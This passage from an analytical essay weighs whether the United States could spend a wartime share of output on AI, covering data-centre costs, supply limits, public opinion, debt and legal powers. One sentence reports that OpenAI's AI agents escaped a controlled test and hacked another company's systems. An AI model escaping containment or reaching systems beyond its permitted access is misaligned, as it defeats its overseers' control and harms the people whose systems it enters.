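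He also expects the companies to ask for that consent in the language of war, because promises of leisure and wealth have not persuaded people. In November 2025 his firm, which tracks news coverage, found a record level of claims that the United States needs heavy AI investment to compete with China. Hunt accepts that China is an adversary but denies that there is an AI arms race. Acheson believed in the Soviet threat and used NSC-68 in much the same way. Officials and companies today could likewise believe in a race with China and still exaggerate it to get the money.

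## What 40 percent of American output would buy in AI

Forty percent of American output is now $13.2 trillion a year, about 18 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. Output for the whole of 2025 was $30.8 trillion, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*, and 40 percent of that is $12.3 trillion, or 17 times the four companies' planned investment. Assuming that the government would spend the full $13.2 trillion on AI data centres and their chips gives the most generous version of the claim, since no wartime government could put its whole military share into one kind of equipment.

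### The order at today's prices

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Estimates of the cost of an AI data centre in 2026 range from $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

In June, analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre built around Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, would cost about $47 billion, as 卜 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. By October they had cut that estimate to $39.5 billion, and they put the cost of a data centre built around OpenAI's own chip at $34.6 billion, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives $50 billion including land and power, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) summarises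 Bloomberg's estimate of about $30 billion for a site in Abilene, Texas.

| Estimate | $ billion per gigawatt | Gigawatts for $13.2 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomberg, Abilene | 30 | 440 |
| Bernstein, October, OpenAI's chip | 34.6 | 382 |
| Bernstein, October, Vera Rubin | 39.5 | 334 |
| Bernstein, June, Vera Rubin | 47.3 | 279 |
| Huang | 50 | 264 |

Most of the disagreement is about hardware. Bloomberg estimated $17.1 billion for chips and servers, while Bernstein's June estimate was $32.3 billion. Bernstein's October figure looks like a fair middle estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $39 billion per gigawatt of total site power if cooling and other equipment add 14 percent to the servers' power use.

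At $39.5 billion, the money would buy 334 gigawatts of data centres every year. By Bernstein's June count, a gigawatt holds 3,557 racks with 72 of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) in each, so the order comes to about 85 million GPUs. Each rack can do 2.52 × 10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second. If the government used all of them for one training run, with the same 100 days and 40 percent of top speed that Berg and Ho assumed, the run would come to

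334 × 3,557 × 2.52 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10³¹ FLOP

Spending 40 percent of American output on AI would buy a training run about 50 times as large as the one estimated to be possible for a programme on the scale of Apollo, and nearly 500,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4.

Suppliers couldn't come close to filling this order. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, so one year's order is about eleven times that total. Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles many of the world's servers, has cited a forecast that the world will add nearly 18 gigawatts of data-centre load a year until 2030, according to 董 in *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元，每年电力成本13亿美元*.

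Electricity would run short first. The United States generates about 4,250 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 485 gigawatts. If the new data centres ran at 71 percent of capacity, the rate Epoch AI uses in its cost model, one year's order would need about half of current generation, and two years' orders would need nearly all of it. American power plants have a combined capacity of roughly 1,300 gigawatts, but much of the unused capacity is solar panels at night, wind farms on still days and plants that utilities keep for summer peaks.

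The best available yardstick for chips is a rough one from 2024. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimated that $2 trillion a year of AI investment would use about all of the 2024 leading-edge output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. At that ratio, $13.2 trillion would require six or seven times that output. TSMC has expanded since, but before that it took about five years to double its capacity.

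AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Bernstein's June estimate implies about 20,600 gigabytes per rack, so the whole order would need some 24 billion gigabytes. Market forecasts for 2026 world shipments are around 4 billion gigabytes, so the order would again take about six years of output at that rate.

### Why money and quantity part

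When a buyer wants far more than suppliers can make, much of the extra money goes into higher prices. Economists describe how strongly suppliers respond with the elasticity of supply, e. If the price rises by 1 percent, the quantity they sell rises by e percent. In the simplest model the quantity Q is proportional to Pᵉ, where P is the price. Spending is S = P × Q, and replacing P with Q^(1/e) makes spending proportional to Q^((1+e)/e). So if spending grows k-fold,

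quantity grows by k^(e/(1+e)) and price grows by k^(1/(1+e))

The table applies this to an 18-fold rise in spending. It starts from 18.5 gigawatts, which is what the four companies' $730 billion would buy at $39.5 billion per gigawatt if they spent all of it on AI.

| Elasticity | Price, times today's | Quantity, times today's | Gigawatts a year | Share of GDP at 2026 prices (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
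| 0.5 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 48 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 78 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 8.7 | 160 | 19 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 18 | 334 | 40 |

These elasticities are illustrative, since nobody has measured how AI suppliers would respond to an 18-fold increase in spending. If spending rose 17-fold instead, the quantities would be 2.6, 4.1 and 8.4.

The last column values the data centres at what they cost before the buying began. At an elasticity of 1, the government would record 40 percent of GDP going to AI, but what it bought would be worth only 9 percent at 2026 prices. The other 31 points would be higher prices. Current prices understated the Soviet war effort, but they would overstate an AI effort. Much of the money would end up as profit for chipmakers, memory makers and owners of land with a power supply, and the economy would give up much less than the budget suggested.

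Diminishing returns also make a smaller programme look better. An increase the size of the Korean War build-up, 9 points of GDP, would raise AI spending to about $3.7 trillion, a little over a quarter of the wartime sum. At an elasticity of 1, that would buy more than half as many data centres as the wartime sum.

A single company can misjudge how much a country could buy because the market responds much more readily to one company's spending. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, mostly for data centres in Tennessee. It can do that partly by outbidding others for the same chips. A government spending 18 times as much as the four biggest buyers would have few competitors to outbid.

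The starting point could also be lower. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Starting from 1.4 percent, the government would multiply spending by 29, and at an elasticity of 1 it would get about 62 gigawatts a year instead of 78.

### What recent prices show

Some evidence suggests that suppliers can meet a rapid rise in demand without a large rise in prices. The four companies' spending rose by 84 percent in a year, while Bernstein's estimate of the cost of a gigawatt barely changed, from $40.5 billion for Nvidia's previous generation to $39.5 billion for Vera Rubin in October. A Vera Rubin rack also does 3.5 times as many operations a second. Many suppliers had expected the increase, however, and had already begun to expand. If spending kept growing by 84 percent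 a year, it would take almost five years to multiply by 18.

Some components face steeper price increases. In June Bernstein expected the price of high-bandwidth memory to rise from about $16.60 to $53 a gigabyte by 2027, which would add roughly $2.7 billion to the cost of a gigawatt. Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, cost 11.3 times as much in May 2026 as in April 2023, when prices were unusually low. According to Exame, the property firm Cushman & Wakefield found that data centre construction costs, excluding chips, had risen by an average of 21 percent per megawatt since late 2024, and that the price of land with available power in the main American markets had risen 51 percent in a year.

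A shortage of one component can hold up everything else. High-bandwidth memory made up only about 12 percent of Bernstein's June price for a rack, but the rest of the rack is useless without it. Buyers will therefore pay several times the old price for memory, and the extra money won't produce more racks until memory makers build new plants. When a product's parts can't replace one another, its elasticity stays close to that of its scarcest part. Mitsubishi's aircraft works in Nagoya had the same problem with bearings in 1942.

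Bernstein lowered its estimate for a rack by 17 percent between June and October, partly because it changed its forecast of memory prices. So the June forecast may have been too high, and all of these prices remain uncertain.

### How long suppliers take

Putting up the building and installing the computers is the quick part. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus data centre in just over four months, though 16 months is usually considered very fast. Huang says that Nvidia's new preassembled systems will cut the time between delivery and use from four or five months to about one. Epoch AI forecast that Fairwater, one of the largest data centres under construction, would take 18 months from the opening of its first phase to full operation.

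Chip plants take much longer to build. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and, after delays, began volume production there at the end of 2024. Such plants need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of these machines and sold between 40 and 55 a year from 2022 to 2025. Before chipmakers could multiply their output by six, ASML and the few specialised firms that supply its lasers and mirrors would have to multiply theirs.

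Memory makers can raise output of the kind AI needs a little sooner by converting production lines from ordinary memory, but that leaves too little memory for phones and laptops. AI chips also need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Aschenbrenner expected packaging and memory to limit AI chip production more than processors would in the near term, because fewer existing plants could do that work.

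Electricity involves the longest waits. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 they were quoting delivery dates near the end of the decade. American power projects that opened in 2023 had typically asked to connect to the grid nearly five years earlier. Epoch AI has found that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. A nuclear plant takes around a decade.

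In a short race, these lead times matter more than the size of the budget. A government that decided in January to spend 40 percent of GDP would be limited to the chip plants, lithography machines and turbines ordered years earlier. The elasticity that year might be 0.5 or lower, and most of the money would not increase production.

### What factories could convert in the 1940s

Wartime governments faced shortages too, but they could convert whole industries to war production. American carmakers switched to aircraft, tanks and engines within about a year, because the machines, foundries and workers that made cars could also make many of the parts in weapons. A car plant can't make advanced chips because it has no clean rooms or lithography machines, and its workers don't know the hundreds of steps that turn a silicon wafer into working processors. Carpinelli and colleagues stress that chipmakers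 have to fine-tune these steps before a plant produces enough good chips to be profitable. More money can get a plant built sooner, but it does much less to speed up the tuning.

The closest equivalent to a converted car plant is a chip plant that already makes advanced chips for other products. Aschenbrenner estimates that AI chips took up less than a tenth of TSMC's leading-edge output in 2024, with most of the rest going into phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Judging by his proportions, present AI spending uses about a third. Converting the other two thirds would give a government a bit less than three times today's quantity of AI chips, or somewhat more allowing for TSMC's expansion since 2024. That is close to the quantity in the first row of the elasticity table. The conversion would also stop most production of new high-end phones and computers, in Europe and Asia as well as America.

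Resources for other parts of the programme are easier to redirect. Builders and electricians can move from houses to data centres. Steel, concrete and copper can be diverted, as they were in 1942. A government could also ration electricity to homes and factories to free up power. Physical infrastructure made up about $15 billion of Bernstein's June figure of $47 billion, so roughly a third of the cost is for things that firms in the wider economy know how to make.

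War could also absorb almost any amount of labour. In 1944, pay, food, ammunition, fuel and similar running costs made up more than 60 percent of American defence purchases. A government that wanted to raise its military share could always draft more people, and it set their pay. Data centres employ few people once they open. For a gigawatt site, Bernstein treats staff costs as negligible next to $1.3 billion a year for electricity and about $7.9 billion for wear on the equipment. An AI programme could hire more researchers, but few people can do frontier research, and other developers already employ most of them.

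Soviet munitions got cheaper as factories made more of them, the opposite of what the elasticity table shows. Chipmakers already produce in very large volumes, so their cost savings from added experience would probably be smaller, though each new generation of chips still does much more computation per dollar.

### The limit runs through Taiwan and South Korea

Shares of GDP measure what a country can divert from its own production, but the United States does not produce most of this hardware. American firms design the chips, but TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make most of them. South Korean companies also dominate high-bandwidth memory, while the American company Micron is a smaller supplier. Carpinelli and colleagues found that American server imports came largely from Mexico and Vietnam, and that their value almost doubled in the first nine months of 2025 from the same period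 a year earlier. Imports of computers and parts were worth more than half of all American investment in information processing equipment.

If half of the $13.2 trillion were spent on imports, those imports would equal 20 percent of American GDP, more than the 17 percent of national income that Britain's net imports reached at their wartime peak.

The countries that supply the chips are also too small to absorb this spending. SIPRI's military spending figures imply that GDP in 2025 was about $0.87 trillion in Taiwan and $1.8 trillion in South Korea. Their combined output of all goods and services, about $2.7 trillion a year, is roughly a fifth of the $13.2 trillion. The American government could pay far more for their chips, which would raise incomes there sharply. But spending more would not let it reassign Korean or Taiwanese workers unless their own governments and employers agreed.

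A war over Taiwan would make this worse. It would probably be the strongest reason for an American government to spend at wartime levels on AI, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. Aschenbrenner is less worried about relying on foreign chip plants, which he compares to foreign uranium deposits. He thinks it matters more that the data centres are on American soil. The comparison works for chips that have already arrived, which would keep running for years, but less well for a race in which the government plans to buy most of its chips after the crisis begins.

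### What a determined state could do

The best reply to the elasticity argument is that governments need not behave like buyers in an ordinary market. A state could order chip plants, memory plants and turbines years before it needed them, as the American government did with aircraft factories in 1940. The table's higher elasticities would then be more realistic, because suppliers respond much more when they have time and a guaranteed buyer.

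The chip and power plants would cost a small fraction of the wartime sum. Aschenbrenner put a very large TSMC plant, starting 100,000 wafers a month, at about $20 billion, and estimated that dozens of them, with matching memory and packaging plants, could cost more than $1 trillion. One trillion dollars is under a tenth of one year's $13.2 trillion. He also put the gas-fired plants for 100 gigawatts at about $100 billion, and calculated that 40 drilling rigs could add enough gas wells to supply them in less than a year. Even if the plants now cost several times as much, a government with a wartime budget could easily afford them. Chipmakers have been reluctant to expand this fast because they fear having empty plants when demand falls. A government could take on that risk, as the Defense Plant Corporation did in the 1940s, by owning the plants or promising to buy their output.

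The federal government could also remove legal obstacles. Aschenbrenner calls the barriers to building data centres on this scale in the United States "entirely self-made", and blames environmental review, utility regulation and permits for stretching projects from a few years to a decade. Berg and Ho point to the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's and which it invoked more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. They think the government could take power from existing plants near two large sites in Texas and Pennsylvania, using only about 2 percent of generating capacity in Texas and 6 percent in Pennsylvania.

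Their case is convincing for the 7.4 gigawatts they had in mind. The wartime order is 45 times as large, and no state has enough nearby plants to requisition for that. Permits also explain only part of the delay. A government can waive an environmental review in a day, but turbines still take time to cast and machine.

Cutting suppliers' profits would make each dollar go further. At Bernstein's price of about $55,000 each, the GPUs in one gigawatt cost $14 billion. If the government forced Nvidia to halve that price, the cost of a gigawatt would fall from $39.5 billion to about $32.5 billion, and $13.2 trillion would pay for 406 gigawatts instead of 334. But the supply of chips would not grow, so the government would run out of things to buy before it had spent the whole sum. The more successfully a state controls prices, the smaller the share of GDP it can spend before reaching the supply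 limit. The American government would also have less power over TSMC, Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix than over American companies, although all three depend on American customers and technology.

With perhaps five years' notice, a government could probably far exceed the 48 gigawatts a year in the table's first row, and possibly reach the 160 in the third. It would need to start spending heavily before it was certain that the race was worth it. Early spending on chip plants and turbines might be a few percent of GDP, because the plants have to exist before anyone can buy their output.

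### If AI raises output

Another reply is that AI could increase the output from which the government takes its share. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that once AI and robots can do nearly all the work people do, including building more robots and factories, the economy could double in a year or less. Workers would no longer be scarce, and growth would depend on how quickly machines could make more machines. Other economists and forecasters who have modelled full automation get similar results under some assumptions.

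If that happened, the wartime peak would no longer be an upper limit, even as a share of GDP. The four companies now spend about 2 percent of GDP on AI. If American output doubled to $66 trillion and all other spending stayed at today's level, AI spending could reach $33.7 trillion, or 51 percent of GDP. The share would reach 40 percent once output had grown by 63 percent, as in the invented economy that started at 2 percent.

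At 2025's growth rate of 2.1 percent, American output would take 23 years to rise by 63 percent. At the 4.3 percent annual rate of the third quarter of 2026, it would take about 12 years. Much of that quarter's growth came from investment, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), so the faster rate reflects spending on building data centres more than growth produced by using them. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that technology investment, net of imports, supplied about a fifth of American growth in the first nine months of 2025.

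They do expect the services that data centres sell to add a similar amount to output soon. They calculate that a rack of Nvidia's previous generation cost about $4.5 million to install, and that cloud companies rented one out for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. A fully used data centre could therefore pay for itself in about a year. Huang's figures are less favourable, with $40 billion of revenue a year from a site that costs $50 billion.

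Those returns could not last if spending rose 18-fold and suppliers met the demand. At Huang's prices, $13.2 trillion would buy 264 gigawatts, which would have to bring in $10.6 trillion a year to match them, about a third of American GDP. That much new computing capacity would sharply lower rents unless AI could do a large part of the economy's work. That is Shulman's condition, so his argument can't rest on today's rental prices. A government in a race might also keep much of the capacity for training and military use and sell very little.

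AI can raise the ceiling only after somebody has built enough computing capacity to develop it, and limited supplies of chip plants, memory and power would slow that first stage. Software that does the work of researchers might design better chips and run existing plants more efficiently within months, but the supply of lithography machines and turbines would still be limited by physical production, at least until robots could do much of it. If the race ended in two or three years, most of the extra output would probably come too late to help pay for it. Over ten years, a state that got ahead early might be able to spend more than 40 percent of its future output on AI, and far more than $13.2 trillion a year.

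## Which wartime conditions hold in an AI race

Shortages of chips, memory and turbines would hold an AI programme well below 40 percent of American output. The government would also have to raise the money, which it did in the 1940s under unusual conditions. Americans feared an enemy, millions of them needed work, Congress gave the president wide powers, and officials could show that companies and the rich were paying too. In late 2026 the United States still has much of the legal authority, but the other conditions are mostly absent.

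### The enemy

Most Americans regard China as a competitor. Only 28 percent called it an enemy in January 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026), and 60 percent called it a competitor. The share calling it an enemy has fallen by a third since 2024:

| Percent calling China an enemy | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January 2026 |
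| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 34 | 38 | 42 | 33 | 28 |
| Republicans | 53 | 53 | 59 | 45 | 44 |
| Democrats | 20 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

*Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Third Way, 2026) reports the same movement among voters. In March, 71 percent of Americans still told Pew they had an unfavourable view of China. But in June 1940, 65 percent expected a victorious Germany to start a war against the United States sooner or later. The questions are too different for a close comparison, though disliking a country is far from expecting it to start a war. Republicans are also three times as likely as Democrats to see China as an enemy, and a large programme could not easily survive that divide.

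Public opinion can move fast. Support for helping England at the risk of war jumped within months as France fell, and a Chinese attack on Taiwan might have a similar effect. So far, the most alarming AI event of 2026 has come from an American company. Over the summer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. The share of Americans who think AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, but that change is about the size of the poll's margin of error, so opinion may not have changed.

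Polls on AI itself show a public that wants caution:

| Poll, 2026 | Wants speed (percent) | Wants caution (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economist/YouGov, May | 2 (too slow) | 71 (too fast) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 23 (staying ahead matters more) | 73 (safe development matters more) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 13 (slowing down would be bad) | 55 (slowing down would be good) |
| AP-NORC, October | 8 (too slow) | 64 (too fast) |

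The first row comes from YouGov (2026), which found in a later poll that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The last row comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten people in that poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

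Americans may still be unwilling to lose. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most want to slow AI development but not stop it, and most also want the United States to develop AI faster than China does. These views are compatible if people think both countries should slow down. A government that wanted to race would probably mention China when asking the public, and it would get an answer more favorable to racing than the AP-NORC pollsters did.

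Gallup asked people in 1941 what they would give up, but none of these 2026 polls did. So they are weak evidence of how much tax the public would accept, though they are good evidence of which direction it prefers.

The US government isn't acting as though it were in an existential race either. It restricts China's access to advanced chips but allows some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). By contrast, the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941.

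### Idle workers

Unemployment fell from 14.6 percent of the civilian labour force in 1940 to about 1 percent by 1944. The official rate stayed between 4 and 5 percent throughout 2025, and the economy has grown quickly since, so it is probably still far below the 1940 figure. A fall from 4.5 percent to the 1944 level would increase the number of people in work by about 3.5 percent.

The wartime economy also drew about ten million people from outside the labour force. That reserve is smaller now. Roughly a quarter of women were working or looking for work in 1940, and more than half are today. Many retired people could return to work, but few of them could help build a chip plant.

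The table shows how much would be left for everything other than AI if AI spending rose from today's 2.2 percent of GDP. The smaller programme adds 9 percentage points, as the Korean War build-up did. GDP is assumed to grow 2.1 percent a year, the 2025 rate, for three years.

| Change in output left for other uses (percent) | AI at 11 percent of GDP | AI at 40 percent of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
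| No growth | −9 | −39 |
| Three years of growth | −3 | −35 |
| Three years of growth and 1 percent unemployment | 0 | −32 |

With full employment and ordinary growth, a programme the size of the Korean build-up would not reduce the total output left for other uses, but living standards would not rise for three years. A programme that took a wartime share of output would shrink everything else by about a third. By comparison, American nonwar output fell by about 10 percent between 1941 and 1943, when civilians were giving up the most.

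These figures leave out higher chip prices and imports, both of which would reduce the loss at first. But Americans would later owe money for any imports bought on credit, as Britain did.

AI might create slack in the economy by putting people out of work. Seven in ten Americans expect it to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and if they are right, the government would have idle workers to hire. But hiring unemployed accountants wouldn't relieve a shortage of lithography machines, and people who blamed AI for losing their jobs would probably be reluctant to make sacrifices for it.

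### Debt and taxes

The federal government entered the Second World War with debt of roughly 50 percent of GDP. At the end of March 2026 it owed the public $31.27 trillion, or 100.2 percent of GDP, according to The Next Web's *The US government and the AI industry are both betting on debt*. The postwar record is 106 percent, from 1946. The Congressional Budget Office expects debt to reach 108 percent of GDP by 2030 and 120 percent by 2036 under current law, even without an emergency.

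The wartime debt looks modest in hindsight mainly because the economy grew so much. The Treasury borrowed more than one and a half times 1940 GDP, but nominal GDP more than doubled by 1945, so the debt-to-GDP ratio only doubled. Part of that growth was inflation, which a modern government could repeat, but the rest came largely from putting idle people to work, which is much harder to repeat.

If the government borrowed 55 percent of the $13.2 trillion, the same share as for the war, that would be about $7.3 trillion a year, or 22 percent of GDP. With the existing deficit of 5.8 percent of GDP, debt would rise by about 28 percentage points a year and reach roughly 180 percent of GDP after three years, before allowing for growth or inflation. At April's ten-year Treasury yield of 4.31 percent, each year of this borrowing would add about $310 billion to annual interest costs, which are already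 around $1 trillion and exceed the defence budget.

High debt doesn't make the programme physically impossible, because the workers and steel come from current output however the government pays for them. Japan has had debt above 200 percent of GDP for years. But as The Next Web points out, Japanese investors hold the vast majority of that debt, whereas the United States borrows from the whole world. Foreign lenders could refuse to lend just when the American government was asking for the most. The Federal Reserve could cap interest rates again, as it did in 1942, but the government would then need something like the wartime price controls to hold down inflation.

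Taxes are a less promising source of funds than the debt figures suggest, because the government already collects and spends much of the added share of GDP that it gained in taxes during the war. It spends $1.33 for each dollar of revenue, which together with the deficit implies revenue of about 17.6 percent of GDP and spending of about 23.4 percent. Revenue rose from 6.7 percent of GDP in 1941 to 19.8 percent in 1945. Wartime taxes could go to the war because the government had little else to pay for. Social Security had begun monthly payments only in January 1940, and Medicare did not exist until 1965. Social Security is now the largest item in the budget, and interest is the second largest.

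If Congress abolished every federal programme, from pensions to the army, it would free only 23 percent of GDP. Any further money would have to come from higher taxes or more borrowing. The American economy could bear higher taxes, since governments at all levels collect about a quarter of GDP, while France collects more than 40 percent. But French voters get pensions and health care in return.

### Legal powers

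The president has more ready-made authority over industry than Roosevelt had in 1940, most of it from the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has since extended it to natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. It allows the president to expand production through loans, purchase commitments and other incentives (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). He can also give government orders priority and, much as the War Production Board did, allocate scarce materials. In 2024 the Biden administration used the Act to make AI companies report the results of their safety tests (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), so it could be used to restrain a race as well as support one.

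Presidents of both parties have interpreted the Act very broadly. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls it a general-purpose tool for subsidising favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. On October 22, 2026, Trump declared petroleum production and refining essential to national defence, which allowed federal funding for oil projects. By that standard, AI data centres would surely qualify too.

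Funding under the Act is tiny compared with the powers it grants. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Congress provided $1 billion in 2025 for energy projects under the Act. An AI programme of 1 percent of GDP would need 330 times as much every year. The fuel plan also shows what the Act can't do. The administration announced $150 million to raise output of gasoline and diesel, but Tom Kloza, an adviser to Gulf Oil, told CBS News that refineries had no slack, "so production can't be added regardless of political will". He thought the Act could speed up some expansions, but not soon enough to help in the short term. In his memo, Trump blames the shortage on long lead times, permits and supply chains, and AI developers have the same complaints about chips and electricity.

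Several wartime powers would need new laws. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property and control wages and prices, but Congress let those parts lapse in 1953. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Drafting people into the military or war work would also require legislation, as would any large tax increase. A president could redirect the existing supply of AI chips within weeks, but would need Congress to raise the share of GDP going to AI by more than a fraction of a percentage point.

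Governments may be able to spend less visibly. In the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) argues that if investors lose faith in AI, governments may feel pressure to support the market for strategic reasons. AI companies are already pursuing government contracts and support. Bego describes her projections as speculative, but the mechanism is plausible, and loan guarantees cost nothing on the day a government signs them. Guarantees would be useful for replacing lost private investment, but much less so for raising spending from 2 percent of GDP to 10, because a programme of that size would attract attention whatever its legal form.

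### Who would gain

Profit taxes, rationing and the draft made the burden of the war look shared, but the burden of an AI build-up would look unequal from the start. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development* summarises an Economist/YouGov poll in which low-paid workers appeared to be at risk, while high earners and technology giants stood to benefit. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes worries about economic fairness as central to the negative views in that poll, in which 51 percent were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25 percent were optimistic.

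Data centres are a visible example of the unfairness. Neighbours complain about the noise, and by the autumn of 2026 the sites had become an issue in several major midterm races. A shipyard in 1942 was noisy too, but it hired thousands of local people. A town with a data centre has to live with the nuisance and some of the extra electricity demand, while most of the income goes elsewhere.

Favouritism would be another source of resentment. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that funding under the Act has gone to energy projects with Republican backing, most recently a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Voters of the other party would be less likely to accept an AI programme if they expected the president to distribute its funding the same way.

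A government could tax the profits, as in wartime, and there would be plenty to tax because so much of the money would end up as suppliers' profit. Congress could tax Nvidia's and Micron's profits, but not most of what TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix earn in Taiwan and South Korea. Scheve and Stasavage's argument about compensation may also apply in a new form, because subsidising AI companies while workers feared for their jobs would look like the state favouring the rich. The public might then accept the subsidies only if AI profits were taxed steeply, although the prospect of such taxes could make the companies less keen to build.

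Wartime consent also relied on trust in the people asking for it. Shortly before Pearl Harbor, most Americans were ready to back a war with Germany if their leaders called it necessary. In 2026, 60 percent told Pew they were not confident in Trump's decisions on China, and 67 percent in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI. Few respondents thought either party had an advantage on AI, so a change of president might not raise trust much.

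### Fear as a reason for limits

In 1941 almost everyone who feared Germany agreed on the need for more weapons, even if they disagreed about using them. In an AI race, people who mainly fear a Chinese lead will want the United States to build faster, while people who mainly fear AI itself will want everyone to build more slowly. Many people are in the second group. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity.

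Some of the people building AI share this fear. By the autumn of 2026, leaders of the main American companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people might lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

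Trump has mostly favored speed. He said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the end of that month he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it cannot be enforced in court, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement by the firms to police themselves. In November he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that superintelligence was "almost completely good" and that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it, although he also said it needed careful watching.

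The United States has also negotiated with its rival. In September it agreed with China to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also said neither side should have illusions about their differences. After Trump met Xi Jinping in November, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this.

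These are small steps, and a crisis could undo them. Still, the United States was not discussing safety standards with Germany in 1941. As long as the two governments treat AI as a shared danger as well as a contest, each will find it hard to persuade its public that only wartime spending can save the country.

### What a mortal risk is worth

One argument seems to justify very high spending even without an enemy. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates what a country should pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value one life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the US GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could reasonably spend 5 to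 10 percent of their income each year to reduce it, provided the spending works.

His formula for the best share of income to spend, s, is

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, about 180. Effectiveness, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With a risk of 1 percent and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

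Jones then builds a fuller model. In his baseline the risk is 1 percent, at most half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which brings the risk down from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. That is slightly more than the American military share at the peak of the Korean War. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

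| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP (percent) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

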